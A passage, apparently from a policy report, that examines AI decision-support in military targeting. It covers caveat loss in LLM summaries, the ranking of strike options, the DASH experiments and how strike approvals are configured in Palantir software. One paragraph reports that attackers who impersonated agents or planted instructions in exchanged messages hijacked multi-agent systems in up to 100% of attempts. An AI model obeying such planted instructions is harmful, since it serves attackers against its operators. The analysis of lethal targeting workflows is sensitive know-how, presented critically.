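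The Friday summary is accurate, since someone did report a launcher there this week. Only the last line states more than the handler knew. It is a natural way to shorten the line above, and the doubt was lost without anyone deciding to remove it.

The summary "Launcher: north of the bridge" loses a lot of information. Suppose that 30% of this handler's "possible launcher" reports are right, and that half of all launchers move on within four days. The chance that the reported launcher is still north of the bridge is then 0.30 × 0.50, or 15%. An officer who read only the summary would have no reason to guess a figure that low.

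A summary can also merge good and bad sources. Say three items mention launchers on the northern road: a drone image that an analyst has checked, an informant's guess, and a social media post by someone who spoke to the same informant. "Three reports place launchers on the northern road" is true, but it gives the guess as much weight as the image and counts the informant twice. An attentive reader of the originals might have noticed the same odd phrase in the post and the informant's report, but the paraphrase removes that clue. If the summary instead describes all three items as "unconfirmed reports", it makes the checked image seem less reliable than it is.

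The order of a list matters too. If five vehicles match the officer's question, the answer has to put one of them first. The model may keep the order in which the search returned them, which might depend on how closely each record's wording matched the question. An officer in a hurry can easily mistake this order for a priority ranking, although no one asked for or checked one, and send the only free drone to look at the first vehicle.

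Developers sometimes ask for this kind of narrowing. Palantir's manual includes a sample prompt for searching old customer complaints and returning "one solution recommendation", without listing what the model found in each email. That is sensible for a help desk, but an assistant given the same instruction for the launcher search would name one vehicle and leave out the other four, along with any report that contradicted the choice.

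### Measured error rates

Researchers have measured the loss of caveats most directly in summaries of science. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original texts. A summary counted as overgeneralised if its conclusions were broader than the original supported, for example if it turned a past-tense finding about the people in one study into a general statement in the present tense. Changing "was seen on Monday" to "is north of the bridge" is the same kind of error. Three of the models, including ChatGPT-4o, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in LLM summaries as in summaries written by people. Most of the models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and newer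 models tended to do worse than older ones.

A second test is closer to the officer's question because it covered current events. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rate about 3,000 answers from four popular assistants. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common weakness, and 31% of the answers had serious problems such as missing or misleading attributions. A fifth had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information.

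These percentages do not apply to MSS. Both teams used public material to test models that have since been replaced, and the news assistants searched the open web, whereas MSS draws on a database that its users control. The kinds of error are more likely to carry over, since intelligence reports depend on caveats at least as much as scientific papers do. Palantir's manuals explain how customers can test their own functions but give no error rates for the Maven tools.

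Even if each step dropped doubts far less often than in the studies, the losses would add up when several steps rewrite the same report. If each of the three steps after the handler's report kept the doubt 95% of the time, it would survive all three 86% of the time (0.95³). Out of 1,000 doubtful reports, about 140 would reach an officer as plain facts.

### Source links, narrow tasks and tests

A link to the source would let the officer open Monday's report and read the word "possible". This guards against a caveat lost in rewriting, but only if the officer clicks the link. It doesn't help with reports that the search never returned. If the search returns five reports and the patrol's report about the logging truck ranks sixth, the answer can cite all five correctly and still omit the truck.

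Builders can also give the LLM less to do. A function in AIP Logic is a chain of blocks, and the LLM may be only one of them, with ordinary software doing the rest. That software could calculate the age of the report, count the sources, and copy the handler's own words into a fixed column next to the label. The model might then write one line of comment, and the date would stay on the screen even if the comment omitted it. But such a tool answers only the questions its builder foresaw, and officers presumably want a chat assistant for the others.

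The third remedy is systematic testing. AIP includes a tool called Evals, which lets builders set up test cases, compare models and, according to Palantir's *AIP architecture*, examine how much results vary between runs. Builders need repeated runs because an LLM can answer the same question differently each time. For the launcher search, a builder could write 100 reports that each contain a doubt and count how many answers keep it. Running the same set before and after the switch from Claude would have shown whether the new models dropped more caveats. It is not public whether anyone did this for MSS.

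A function could keep the doubt in all 100 test reports and still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%, by the usual statistical bound (95% confidence). At 3%, a staff that processes 10,000 doubtful reports would lose the doubt in 300 of them. This bound also assumes that the test reports resemble the real ones. A builder who writes them in clean, complete sentences may learn little about how the function handles a hurried note that uses the abbreviation "poss."

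## How options for action are generated and ranked

Once an officer has nominated a vehicle as a target, the staff has to work out what could strike it. In *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*, a column hostile to the software, Bivens quotes the Pentagon's AI chief demonstrating MSS. The user moves a detection into the targeting workflow with "left click, right click, left click". Another workflow then generates courses of action against the nominated target and helps to choose a weapon.

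Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, observed that most work on decision aids had gone into collecting and fusing data, and they called developing decision options a "new frontier".

### From a nominated target to a short list

A staff can shortlist options by removing those that will not work, scoring the rest and showing the best few. Suppose the vehicle labelled "launcher" has stopped under trees, the staff expects it to stay for 30 minutes, and seven units might be able to strike it. These numbers, like all those for the launcher search, are invented.

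| Candidate (invented numbers) | Time to strike | Chance of destroying the vehicle | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern rocket battery | 8 min | 0.6 | Passes |
| Aircraft with a small guided bomb | 22 min | 0.8 | Passes |
| Southern rocket battery | 6 min | 0.6 | Fails: target is 14 km out of range |
| Aircraft with a large bomb | 15 min | 0.9 | Fails: blast would reach a clinic in a no-strike zone |
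| Aircraft on its way home | 12 min | 0.8 | Fails: no bombs left |
| Aircraft on alert at a distant base | 28 min | 0.8 | Fails: not enough fuel to return |
| Armed drone | 35 min | 0.7 | Fails: five minutes too late |

These checks are hard constraints, so an option that fails one is removed whatever its other advantages. Any errors in the data carry over into the results. If the northern battery has just fired its last rockets but has not reported it, the battery stays on the list. The large bomb, which has the highest chance of success, also stays on the list if nobody has marked the clinic as a no-strike zone.

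Hard constraints also exclude options that narrowly miss a limit. The drone misses the 30-minute limit by five minutes, and the filter rejects it just as it would reject a drone that needs five hours. Yet the limit was only an estimate of how long a driver would stay parked, and the drone was the only candidate that could have watched the vehicle for a while before firing.

Two options remain, and the software has to put one of them first. The battery is quicker and the aircraft is more likely to succeed. A simple score would be

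score = w × K + (1 − w) × (1 − t/30)

where K is the chance of destroying the vehicle, t is the time to strike in minutes, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much K counts compared with speed. At w = 0.5 the battery scores 0.67 and the aircraft 0.53. At w = 0.8 the aircraft leads by 0.69 to 0.63. The order reverses at exactly 0.7, so an officer who sees only the ranking cannot tell whether the battery is much the better choice or whether somebody happened to set w at 0.69. The order matters because people tend to lean on the first option they see.

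### Several targets and too few weapons

Scoring one target at a time can go wrong when several targets compete for the same weapons. The standard mathematical form of this is the weapon-target assignment problem, which looks for the plan that leaves the enemy with the least:

minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

The index j numbers the targets and i numbers the types of weapon. Vⱼ is the value of target j, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that one weapon of type i destroys it. The planner chooses xᵢⱼ, the whole number of weapons of type i to send against target j, and cannot assign more weapons of any type than the force has. The term (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ is the chance that target j survives those weapons. Π multiplies these chances over all types of weapon to give the target's overall chance of survival, and Σ multiplies that chance by Vⱼ and adds up the results for all targets. The total is the target value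 expected to survive the attack.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are two targets, a launcher worth 10 and a radar worth 6, and one weapon each of types A and B. Weapon A has a 0.8 chance of destroying the launcher and a 0.7 chance of destroying the radar. For weapon B, the chances are 0.6 and 0.2 respectively.

Sending the best weapon to the most valuable target does not always minimise the expected value of the targets that survive. Suppose a launcher is worth 10 and a radar is worth 6. The launcher has a 0.2 probability of surviving weapon A and 0.4 of surviving weapon B, while the radar's probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8. Assigning A to the launcher and B to the radar gives an expected surviving value of 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.8 = 6.8. Swapping them reduces it to 10 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.3 = 5.8. A is the stronger weapon against both targets, but its advantage over B is much larger against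 the radar.

| Plan | Surviving value if the radar is worth 6 | If the radar is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A on launcher, B on radar | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| A on radar, B on launcher | **5.8** | 4.9 |
| Both on launcher | 6.8 | **3.8** |
| Both on radar | 11.4 | 10.7 |

If the radar is worth 3 instead of 6, the best plan assigns both weapons to the launcher and none to the radar. The weapons and targets are the same; the only difference is the value that somebody assigned to the radar, perhaps days earlier, when the commander set priorities. The best plan changes at a value of about 4.6, so rating the radar 5 instead of 4 determines whether it is attacked. Few officers could explain why it deserves one rating over the other.

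The formula also assumes that every target has been correctly identified. In the launcher search, a flagged vehicle had only a 27% chance of being a launcher before any other evidence came in. If an ordinary truck has no military value, the planner should enter 2.7 for such a vehicle instead of 10. With the radar at 3, the best plan is then to send A to the radar and B to the vehicle, instead of both weapons to the vehicle. Even this correction gives no weight to the harm of destroying a civilian truck. To account for that harm, a planner must add a penalty for it or require a minimum level of confidence as a hard constraint.

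Wrong kill chances also distort the result. In a 2025 experiment, software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud, according to Robert Claude, a Space Force major general quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Suppose B is such a weapon, and cloud cuts its chance of success to 0.1 against either target. Software that ignores the cloud still recommends A for the radar and B for the launcher and calculates 5.8, but the true figure is 10.8. Sending A to the launcher and B to the radar would have reduced it to 7.4.

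The multiplication assumes that weapons succeed or fail independently. If both weapons are assigned to the launcher, the formula gives the launcher an 8% chance of surviving. But if both weapons use the same coordinates, and there is a 10% chance that the coordinates are wrong enough to make both miss, the launcher's chance of surviving is at least 10%.

In the formula's basic form, the best plan uses every available weapon that has some chance of success, because each one lowers the total. This changes only if the planner adds a penalty for using a weapon. The formula does not include the option of waiting for a better look at the vehicle.

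Ten different weapons can be assigned to ten targets in ten billion ways, too many for a person to check by hand, and no known method quickly finds the best plan in every large case. Some programs look for a good plan instead, and some can also calculate how far it might be from the best one. Planners face the same problem on a far larger scale in the 72-hour air tasking cycle. CSET thinks AI could give them a chance to rethink that cycle.

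### Rules, optimisers and models

Software can rank options using fixed rules, mathematical optimisation, a model trained on data or a language model. These methods differ in how easily someone can predict the output, check it and find the cause of errors.

| Method | Predictability | What a reviewer can check | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The same inputs give the same answer | Each rule separately | A case that nobody foresaw, or a sharp cut-off |
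| Optimisation | The same inputs usually give the same answer, though ties and time limits can change it | Values, chances and constraints, and whether another plan scores better | An exact answer to a badly stated problem |
| Learned model | Usually stable after training, but hard to foresee in unfamiliar cases | Results on test cases, less often the reasons | Copying habits in the training data |
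| Language model | The answer can change with the wording or from one run to the next | The written plan, though the reasons given may not be what produced it | A convincing plan that breaks a constraint or leaves out a fact |

A model trained on past decisions can reproduce the habits of the officers who made them. If officers under pressure usually chose the quickest strike option, the model may learn to rank quick options first, whether or not they were better. Officers who then accept its first suggestion add more such choices to the record of past decisions.

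The need for an explanation can conflict with the need to handle a lot of data. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions*, Burns, Collier and colleagues (2021) scored eight AI methods for use in naval air and missile defence. Where an explanation was mandatory, they rated regression and association rules well suited and neural networks poorly suited. Where a method had to handle a hundred or more inputs, they reversed these ratings, and none of the eight scored well on both requirements. The scores are the team's judgements and predate the use of language models for this work, but the conflict remains. A weapon choice that depends on terrain, weather, fuel, enemy radar and the position of every friendly unit soon has a hundred inputs.

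Association rules are if/then statements that a program derives from data, so software can consist of rules that no person wrote.

A developer can also combine methods. A language model might turn the commander's written guidance into constraints and weights, an optimiser might assign the weapons, and fixed rules might check the plan for range and fuel. The final check would catch an aircraft that cannot return to base, but not a misreading of the guidance. For example, the language model could turn "Avoid damage to the northern bridge if possible" into a hard constraint that removes every strike near the bridge, or into a weight so small that it never changes the ranking. The resulting plan would pass the check in either case.

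### Whether Maven's ranking is rule-based

Public evidence does not establish how MSS generates and ranks options. CSIS refers to a "recommendation algorithm" that can propose and rank assets for a strike but does not identify the method behind it. People often describe the option layer in command software as rule-based, which suggests that somebody wrote each step and can say what it will do. That is a reasonable guess for MSS, because ordinary code could calculate and sort the times, distances and fuel figures that users compare in the Pentagon's demonstrations, but an optimiser or a trained model could produce the same screen.

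Other tools use more than rules to propose actions. According to CSIS, Sean Batir, formerly of NGA, said that LLMs can help analysts develop courses of action. In one Palantir example from March 2026, an AI agent recommended next steps.

In June the U.S. Department of War (the Pentagon) described a system called Agent Network for its commands in the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department says Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously. "Rule-based" therefore cannot describe everything that now gives options to American commanders, although the department's description does not establish how MSS ranks one aircraft above another.

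Someone with access to MSS could find out fairly quickly how it ranks options. They could submit the same target and data twice to see whether the order stays the same, change one aircraft's fuel to see whether its rank changes as the supposed rule predicts, and ask whether the developers fitted any of the weights to past decisions.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The most detailed public results on machine-generated options come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments in Las Vegas that began in April 2025. Companies and a military coding team write small programs and then test them with battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight.

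Each DASH experiment covers one part of the battle managers' job. Henley (2025) explains in an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, that the first tools had to determine which actions towards something on the battlefield were possible, permissible and desirable. These actions included rescue and resupply as well as attack. Battle managers worked through one scenario without the tools and then a similar one with them.

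The second experiment dealt with choosing a weapon. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), the software read each tasking order and produced a ranked list of weapons, often with its reasoning. The third experiment required complete courses of action. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives the example of a bomber that could approach a target from several directions, each with different risks and different needs for refuelling, reconnaissance and attacks on air defences.

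| Experiment | Teams | People alone | Software or people with software | Quality of the options | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Four companies, one military team | Baseline | Decisions in a seventh of the time | Three times as many valid solutions; errors on par with people | Henley |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Six companies, one military team | About 16 minutes, 3 options | About 8 seconds, 10 options | Errors on par with people; about 70% workable for one company | The War Zone, DefenseScoop |
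| DASH 3, September 2025 | Six companies, one military team | About 19 minutes, 48% workable | Under a minute | 97% workable for the best tool | Henley |

The software was much faster in every experiment, but the exact figures are uncertain. Eight seconds against 16 minutes is a 120-fold difference, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind DASH, told DefenseScoop that the machines were sixteen times as fast. An airman who took part estimated the baseline at ten minutes. Ohlund also spoke of thirty times as many solutions, while General Claude's figures were ten options against three. They may have been describing different tools or measurements. Practice may also explain part of the gain in the first experiment, because the battle managers used the tools only after completing a scenario without them.

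The share of workable options matters more as the number of options grows. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes for one problem, so in practice the software's ranking determines which options anyone reads. If 70% are workable, 90 of the 300 are not. At 97%, the rate for the best tool in DASH 3, nine would still be unworkable, and the average does not show whether those nine are ranked near the top or the bottom.

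The company with the 70% result had only two weeks to write its code. According to Ohlund, correcting a single algorithm could have raised the result above 90%. That means one fault spoiled at least a fifth of the tool's recommendations, which is less likely to happen when a dozen planners each make their own mistakes.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives several reasons to discount the DASH 3 result of 97% against 48%. The human participants were mostly trained for air operations, but their problems included a strange electromagnetic signal and a disabled Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. They had about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents to absorb and one hour to solve the problems, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. The team behind the best tool had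 adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. In wartime, someone would have to do that work before the software could start its one-minute run.

The two percentages also differ in kind, because one is the result of the best of seven tools and the other describes the people's options in general. Henley gives no figure for the other six tools.

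Some of the handicaps would also exist in a real war. Officers will face unfamiliar problems under stress, and software will retain the range of every missile in a document that they read once. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund told Breaking Defense. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a well-prepared tool can help people with a problem outside their training. It did not compare the tool with an experienced crew planning a familiar kind of strike. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps in developing an executable plan.

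Ohlund also said that his team had seen no hallucinations in DASH 3, although even the best tool produced some unworkable options. The experiment was a weak test of whether developers had solved July's problem with infrared weapons and cloud, because the simulation did not fully include weather and the organisers announced effects such as closed airfields manually.

In 2026 the Air Force began to connect the tools. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) describes a May experiment that linked three programs, often from different companies. The first identified and categorised things on the battlefield, the second matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and the third generated courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said his team completed five or six taskings in the time it had needed for one a week earlier. The Air Force can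 replace a weak program in this arrangement without rebuilding the rest, but an error in the first program can carry through to the last.

Another DASH followed in July. Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Air Combat Command, 2026) reports that the tools recommended actions against targets and generated courses of action, and that the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the scenario. This is a useful test because such a change can make a workable option forbidden within seconds. The article gives neither times nor the share of options that were workable, so the results cannot be compared with those of DASH 3.

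### Language models as planners

A language model can draft a course of action from a written order, without anyone first turning the order into values and constraints. Army researchers introduced an early American example, COA-GPT, in 2024. It used a general-purpose LLM to write battle plans for a military scenario built in the video game StarCraft II. The game could show whether the simulated force reached its objective, but it left out most of the things that cause real plans to fail.

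COA-GPT has since become a testbed. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes a version in which researchers can swap components and leaders can draw on a shared map to show what they want. The map addresses the difficulty of communicating intent to the software, which the Army's researchers regard as a major obstacle. Drawing a movement on the map may be less ambiguous than describing it in writing.

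*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a system that uses a large language model as one component. Park, Shim and Kim work at South Korea's defence ministry, a university and the state's defence research agency. In their design, the language model interprets the operational plan while other software analyses terrain and enemy forces. The system then develops courses of action and tests them in wargames before a person chooses one. It would combine rules, which people can interpret, with learned models, which handle large amounts of changing data better but are harder to explain.

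Whether a plan for moving a brigade is good depends on what the enemy does. The staff therefore has to predict the enemy's courses of action before it can test its own, and Park and colleagues warn that a poor prediction can ruin the resulting plan. If the software predicts an attack along the coast, it may rank five plans correctly for that attack even though all five would fail against an attack through the hills.

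In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), Braga, Barbieri and colleagues at Brazil's Aeronautics Institute of Technology propose a coordinating agent that divides a request among specialised agents, each with access to only some of the data and tools. The agents can rank targets, but by criteria the command has set in advance, such as how critical a target is, how long the opportunity will last and which units are available. Each recommendation must include its supporting evidence, and a person must approve any that would affect weapons.

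Braga and colleagues acknowledge that their design is a concept without a prototype, and they point to weaknesses in its components. In the studies they cite, LLM agents performed satisfactorily on short tasks but much worse on long ones, where they made planning errors, lost information from earlier steps and built on their own mistakes. In other tests, attackers who impersonated one agent or planted instructions in the material that agents exchanged succeeded in up to 100% of attempts against systems without adequate safeguards. Newer models can handle longer tasks, so the first result may soon be out of date. The second depends less on the model's skill, because an agent that accepts a forged message can plan well and still serve the attacker's aims.

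Current tests only partly show how well language models plan military action. Park and colleagues discuss experiments in which recent frontier models played the leaders of opposing countries in a simulated crisis. The models could respond to an adversary and reason about escalation, but the task was very different from checking whether a bomber could reach a tanker. DASH 3 was closer to that kind of problem. Its organisers worried that LLMs might not know military jargon and acronyms, but the published accounts do not identify which of the tools used an LLM, so the 97% cannot be treated as a score for language models.

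The Brazilian researchers suggest a better test for a future prototype. Experts would first list the courses of action they consider good, and evaluators would compare the software's list with theirs. The evaluators would also record how often people overrode a recommendation, how long approval took and how performance changed as tasks grew longer. If the experts list five good options and the software offers ten, including four of the five, its recall is 80% (the share of the experts' options it found) and its precision is 40% (the share of its own options that are on the experts' list). Recall is useful because it accounts for good options the software missed, which the share of its options that are workable does not. Precision is harder to interpret, since one of the software's six other options may be a good idea that no expert had.

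### Options that never appear

An officer can reject the options on the screen but cannot easily choose one that the software leaves out. Many people help decide what is left out, and few of them are present when the officer chooses. In the launcher search, an intelligence analyst estimated the 30 minutes, the commander's staff set the weight given to speed, and a programmer decided how many options to display. The options also omit any unit whose data does not reach the software. In the MSS demonstrations that CSIS describes, users compare strike assets in the vicinity of the target, so someone has also decided how close an asset must be to be included.

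The wording of the task can remove more options than any of these settings. The U.S. Department of War defines the function of the DASH 2 tools as finding the best weapon to destroy an identified target. That task does not call for options such as watching the target for another hour, jamming its radio or leaving it alone. The first DASH experiment began at an earlier stage, by considering which actions were possible, permissible and desirable. If a headquarters buys only the weapon-matching tool, its staff still have to consider those actions without a prompt from the tool.

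People also leave options out. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when something needed investigating, he automatically thought of aircraft such as the RC-135, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. He said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment, and he valued the software because its ranked list included options he would not otherwise have thought of.

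Ohlund compares the software to a good staff officer, who packages the options so that the right commander receives a high-quality "menu of decisions". Staff officers have always left some options off that menu, but a commander can ask them why the drone is missing. With software, the commander can find out only if the designers made it record rejected options and the reasons for rejecting them. Software also omits the same options more consistently than people do. Two staffs might disagree about whether 35 minutes is too late, but a limit in shared software can remove the drone from the menu at every headquarters that uses it.

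The software could keep the rejected options without cluttering the screen by grouping them by reason and leaving the groups closed until someone asks to see them. It could also highlight options that failed by a small margin. An entry such as "Armed drone: 35 minutes, limit 30" takes up one line and might prompt the officer to ask who estimated the 30-minute limit.

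## How a person authorises a strike in the software

When an officer picks the rocket battery or the aircraft from the menu, the strike may still need authorisation. Other people may first have to agree that the vehicle is a legitimate target and that the likely harm to civilians is acceptable. Command software records these agreements, and its builders can make it hold back the order until everyone required has agreed.

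### One target on the board

Palantir's tool for this is Target Workbench. The company's 2023 brochure, *Target Workbench*, describes a board with a column for each stage of targeting, from identification to damage assessment. Users move each target across the columns as the work proceeds, and each armed force can name and arrange the columns to fit its own procedure.

In the launcher search, an imagery analyst might put the flagged vehicle in a column called "In Investigation" and attach the drone image. When she is satisfied, she moves it to "Sent for Approval", and an officer with a different role takes over. In the brochure's example, an imagery analyst can see only those two columns. The restriction protects secrets and can stop analysts from approving their own nominations. It could also make mistakes harder to correct. If the analyst looked at the image again an hour later and realised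 that the vehicle was a truck, the target might already be in a column she could not open.

Besides the image, the tool can show the officer how quickly the intelligence goes out of date and whether anything near the target is on the no-strike list, a database of hospitals, schools and other places that forces must not attack. An "Approvals" setting determines whose agreement a target needs, and an "Activities" tab lists the changes users have made to it. The brochure mentions approvals in connection with sensitive targets and contexts, so somebody has to define "sensitive". A vehicle might need one approval if it is alone under trees but three if it is beside a clinic.

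The MSS board may look different. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, an annotated transcript of Stanley's March 2026 demonstration, lists four columns: deliberate, dynamic, in execution and complete. Stanley said every column "produces a different type of decision-making process". The software's top match could reach the target in 4 minutes 23 seconds, and the demonstration ended with the target destroyed and no collateral damage. No column is named for approval or legal review. Those steps may happen inside a column or on another screen, or the demonstrators may have skipped them to save time, so the video is poor evidence either way.

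### Conditions on a click

Palantir's public manuals describe how a customer can make an approval depend on certain conditions. The manuals are general, with examples about airlines and personnel departments, and do not cover how the Pentagon has configured MSS.

Users of the Ontology change data through actions. Palantir's *Action types* defines an action as a single transaction that changes one or more objects. The person who builds the action decides in advance which properties it changes, what the user has to enter and which side effects follow, such as a notification to a colleague.

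Palantir's *Submission criteria* describes the conditions that the software checks before an action runs. A condition can depend on the user, such as whether they belong to a certain group, or on the data. In the manual's example, an airline lets only flight controllers change the aircraft assigned to a flight, and only to an aircraft still in operation. The builder can require that all, any or none of the conditions be met, and writes the message that appears when a condition fails.

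For the launcher search, an action called "Approve strike" might have five conditions, all invented here.

| Condition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| User's groups include "engagement authority, north" | Whether the person at the keyboard is that user |
| Target status is "validated" | Whether the vehicle is a launcher |
| Legal review is "complete" | How closely the lawyer looked |
| Number of no-strike conflicts is 0 | Whether the list includes every protected site |
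| Expected civilian deaths are below 0.25 | Whether the estimate is right |

If the conditions fail, the action's side effects do not run either, according to Palantir's *Permissions*. This is an advantage over paper because hurried staff who forget to consult the lawyer cannot proceed while the legal field is empty. But the software only compares one stored value with another, so the word "complete" in that field satisfies the condition whether the lawyer spent an hour or ten seconds on the case.

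Whoever builds the action has a lot of influence over the approval. If the builder joined the five conditions with "any" instead of "all", an officer in the right group could approve a strike with the other four unmet. Anyone who can set up an action can also configure its side effects, although some connections to outside systems need extra permissions. A programmer with no authority to order a strike could determine what happens when a colonel approves one. A military customer presumably reviews such changes, and has reason to treat them as seriously as changes to the rules of engagement.

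The manual warns that a change to the data may succeed even if the notification about it fails, and that the software sends a notification only to recipients who have access to all the data in it. Suppose the analyst finds a way to change "launcher" to "truck", and the action should alert the officer and the lawyer. If the message includes the radio intercept and the lawyer has no clearance for intercepts, the lawyer will not receive the alert and will still be treating the target as a launcher after the database has been corrected.

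### Engagement authority and expected harm

The conditions in the table are only as good as the military procedure behind them. Engagement authority is the power to order an attack on a given kind of target in given circumstances. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, describes how Britain allocates this authority. A Targeting and Effects Directive defines what forces may target and who can take which decisions. Rules of engagement then set the circumstances in which forces may use their weapons. Commanders can delegate many decisions, but ministers and senior officials keep those on the most sensitive targets, so a request for approval may have to go from the front line to the top of the defence ministry and the decision back again.

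In a large war, commanders have to delegate. According to a sworn declaration by Stanley, reported in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, US forces had used AI to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets in Iran within 96 hours. One person approving every target without sleep would have had less than three minutes for each. Many people must have held the authority to approve targets, or commanders must have approved many of the targets in advance.

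Before the strike, a legal adviser advises the commander on whether it would comply with international humanitarian law (IHL) and the rules of engagement, and the commander decides. IHL requires the decision-maker to be reasonably certain that the target is a military objective, but it gives no percentage that someone could copy into a condition on a form.

Collateral damage estimation forecasts the harm that a particular weapon would do to civilians and civilian property around a particular aim point. The staff works out what the blast could reach and how many people are likely to be there at the time of the strike. It then looks for ways to reduce the harm, such as a smaller bomb, a different direction of attack or a later time. Tollast and colleagues write that militaries must quantify and mitigate the risk, and that someone with the authority to accept it must then do so. HCSS (2025),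 a Dutch research institute, notes that militaries often use AI-DSS in this step too.

The estimate can hide an error from an earlier stage. Suppose the staff expects the aircraft's small bomb to kill 0.1 civilians near the trees, which means one death in ten such strikes. This figure and the others here are invented. After the radio intercept, the vehicle had a 79% chance of being a launcher and so a 21% chance of being an ordinary truck. If such a truck carries two civilians, and the bomb has a 0.8 chance of destroying it and killing them, the expected number of deaths inside the vehicle is

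0.21 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.34

The total is then 0.44, more than four times the estimate on the screen. An estimate that assumes the target has been correctly identified leaves out the two people in the truck. Under the table's limit of 0.25, the officer could approve the strike based on the on-screen estimate but would have to refer it to a superior if the figure were 0.44.

A numerical limit of this kind determines who may authorise a strike, while the legal test of proportionality requires that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A strike with 0.1 expected civilian deaths can fail that test if destroying the vehicle would achieve almost nothing.

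### Four decisions in one approval

"Approve strike" combines four decisions. Each rests on different facts, and new information can overturn one without affecting the others.

| Decision | In the invented launcher search | What could overturn it ten minutes later |
|---|---|---|
| This is a valid target | The vehicle is a launcher and the rules allow an attack on it | The intercepted signal came from another vehicle |
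| This weapon suits it | The aircraft's small bomb can reach and destroy it | The aircraft is running out of fuel |
| The expected harm is acceptable | Few civilians are near the trees | A bus stops beside them |
| Fire now | Waiting would gain nothing | A friendly patrol enters the area |

An action can change several properties in one transaction, so a single button could mark the vehicle as validated, assign the aircraft, accept the expected harm and send the order. The software would record all four decisions under the same name and time, whether the officer had considered each one or had thought carefully about the bomb and assumed that someone else had identified the vehicle.

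Maven's first live-fire strike, in 2020, came close to this arrangement. According to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), an AI program searched images for targets and selected a decommissioned tank on an Army training range. Soldiers confirmed that the program had the right object, and their confirmation led directly to the system's message instructing a HIMARS rocket launcher to fire. This did little harm on a training range, because the organisers had presumably settled the other three decisions beforehand.

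Combining the decisions can make sense when one officer holds the authority for all four, or when a vehicle is about to leave and there may not be time for four separate forms. Separate approvals are most useful when the facts change. Switching from the aircraft to the rocket battery changes the expected harm but does not affect whether the vehicle is a launcher. If the software stores the approvals separately, its builders can make a change of weapon cancel the harm approval but keep the target approval. With one combined approval, they must either require the whole approval again or let the old one cover a weapon whose effects nobody has assessed.

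### From approval to the weapon

According to a U.S. Department of War article, the 138th Field Artillery Brigade used Maven with a fire control element in Jordan. Operations staff checked the information against the commander's objective. Once they had confirmed it, the information could pass to AFATDS, the Army's artillery command system, to generate fire missions. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that Maven had done this in combat operations by 2023. The Army is building a successor to AFATDS. In a May 2025 test, the new software sent a fire mission to a HIMARS launcher, which carried it out without firing a rocket, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's developing artillery execution suite completes first end-to-end fires thread*.

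A plan sent to AFATDS can be an order to fire, if a person has already approved it, or a proposal that a person still has to decide on. Breaking Defense (2020) described an Army program called SHOT that matched weapons to targets and sent its recommended plan directly to AFATDS, where commanders could choose whether to carry it out.

People further along the chain do not always correct a poor approval. The crew of a rocket launcher can refuse an order or report that friendly troops are in the way. But if they receive only coordinates and an instruction to fire, they have little basis for judging whether the vehicle they are targeting, 40 kilometres away, is a launcher.

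*Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, by Rozouvan for the defence publisher Janes, reports, from conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026, that elements of the company's platform can be automated to the point where a person approves a target and the system completes the connection from sensor to weapon. This platform is the software behind MSS. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on from a phone or tablet.

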